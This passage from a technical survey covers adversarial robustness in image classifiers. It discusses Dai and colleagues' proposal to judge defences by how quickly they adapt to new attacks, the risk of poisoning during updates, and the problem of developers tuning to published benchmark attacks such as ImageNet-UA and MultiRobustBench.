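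Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal acknowledge that their bounds can be very loose and may poorly predict the loss under new attacks. The measured gains are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

### Judging a defence by how fast it adapts

The worst-case score of 3.30 led some of the same researchers to propose a different standard. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that no single model is likely to withstand every present and future attack, so a defence should include a way to update the model quickly. They call this property adversarial resilience. A defender who has it meets four conditions:

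- The error under known attacks stays below a limit $\delta_k$.
- The error under a new attack stays below a looser limit $\delta_u$.
- Within a time $\Delta t$ of the new attack's appearance, an updated model brings the error under that attack down to $\delta_k$.
- Accuracy on unaltered inputs stays high throughout.

A social media company might accept that a new trick gets 60% of harmful posts past its filter on the first day, provided that an update reduces this to 20% within a week. A conventional benchmark would record only the first figure. Judging a defense by how quickly it recovers suits such filters because one missed post does limited damage. It is much less suitable for a face-recognition lock, where a single successful attack may be all an intruder needs.

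In the full problem, the defender receives only the altered inputs, without their correct labels or original versions. An attacker can exploit this by sending inputs designed to corrupt the model's update, a method called poisoning. Learning the new attack may also make the model less robust to old ones. Montasser and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by assuming that the learner receives the correct class after each successful attack.

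Dai and colleagues therefore also define an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender eventually learns how the new attack works, as when researchers publish it or a company's security team discovers it. The defender can then run the attack on labelled training images, so missing labels and poisoned inputs are no longer an obstacle. Retraining from scratch on all known attacks each time is slow. Croce and Hein's short fine-tuning is a natural starting point, but they designed it for norm balls, and Dai and colleagues consider it unclear whether it works for other attacks.

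No work had addressed this setting directly when the proposal appeared in 2024. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* followed in 2025 with experiments that combine continual training with regularization. Its results for single attacks show why the defender can't simply replace the old training attack with the new one. Switching from L∞ to StAdv training, for example, could remove nearly all the protection against L∞ noise.

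A fair test of adaptation is hard to design because the order of the attacks may favour one method over another, and the score has to include the time each update takes. Dai and colleagues call for a standard benchmark that addresses both problems.

### When the test attacks become known

Developers can tune their defences to any published suite, either by training on its attacks or by trying many defences and keeping the one with the highest score. For this reason, Kang and colleagues advise against adversarial training on their six test attacks, and Kaufmann and colleagues forbid any use of the eight main attacks in building a defence. Developers can still learn what the attacks look like from published results, and training on images with artificial snow would prepare a network for the snow attack without using the attack itself.

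The 2025 experiments on continual adaptation include networks trained on glitch and kaleidoscope, two ImageNet-UA attacks originally meant for testing. This is legitimate when studying how to adapt to known attacks, but a good score against those two no longer shows that a network can handle attacks it has not seen.

An organiser could keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly. Other researchers could then not reproduce the results until the organiser released the attacks, and reproducibility is one of the main advantages of RobustBench. A benchmark with a public norm-bounded test and a smaller secret set of attacks would keep some of the benefits of each. The published suites are still useful for finding weaknesses, since a low score against a known attack is informative even if developers have already seen it.

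The CIFAR-10 networks that Talluri tested in 2026 had L∞ accuracies of up to 71% on RobustBench. The leading published results for the broader suites date from 2023. DINOv2 scored 27.7% on ImageNet-UA, and the top scores on the MultiRobustBench leaderboards were 67.76 on average and 3.30 in the worst case. These results are a baseline for judging networks in 2026, though newer networks may well have passed them.
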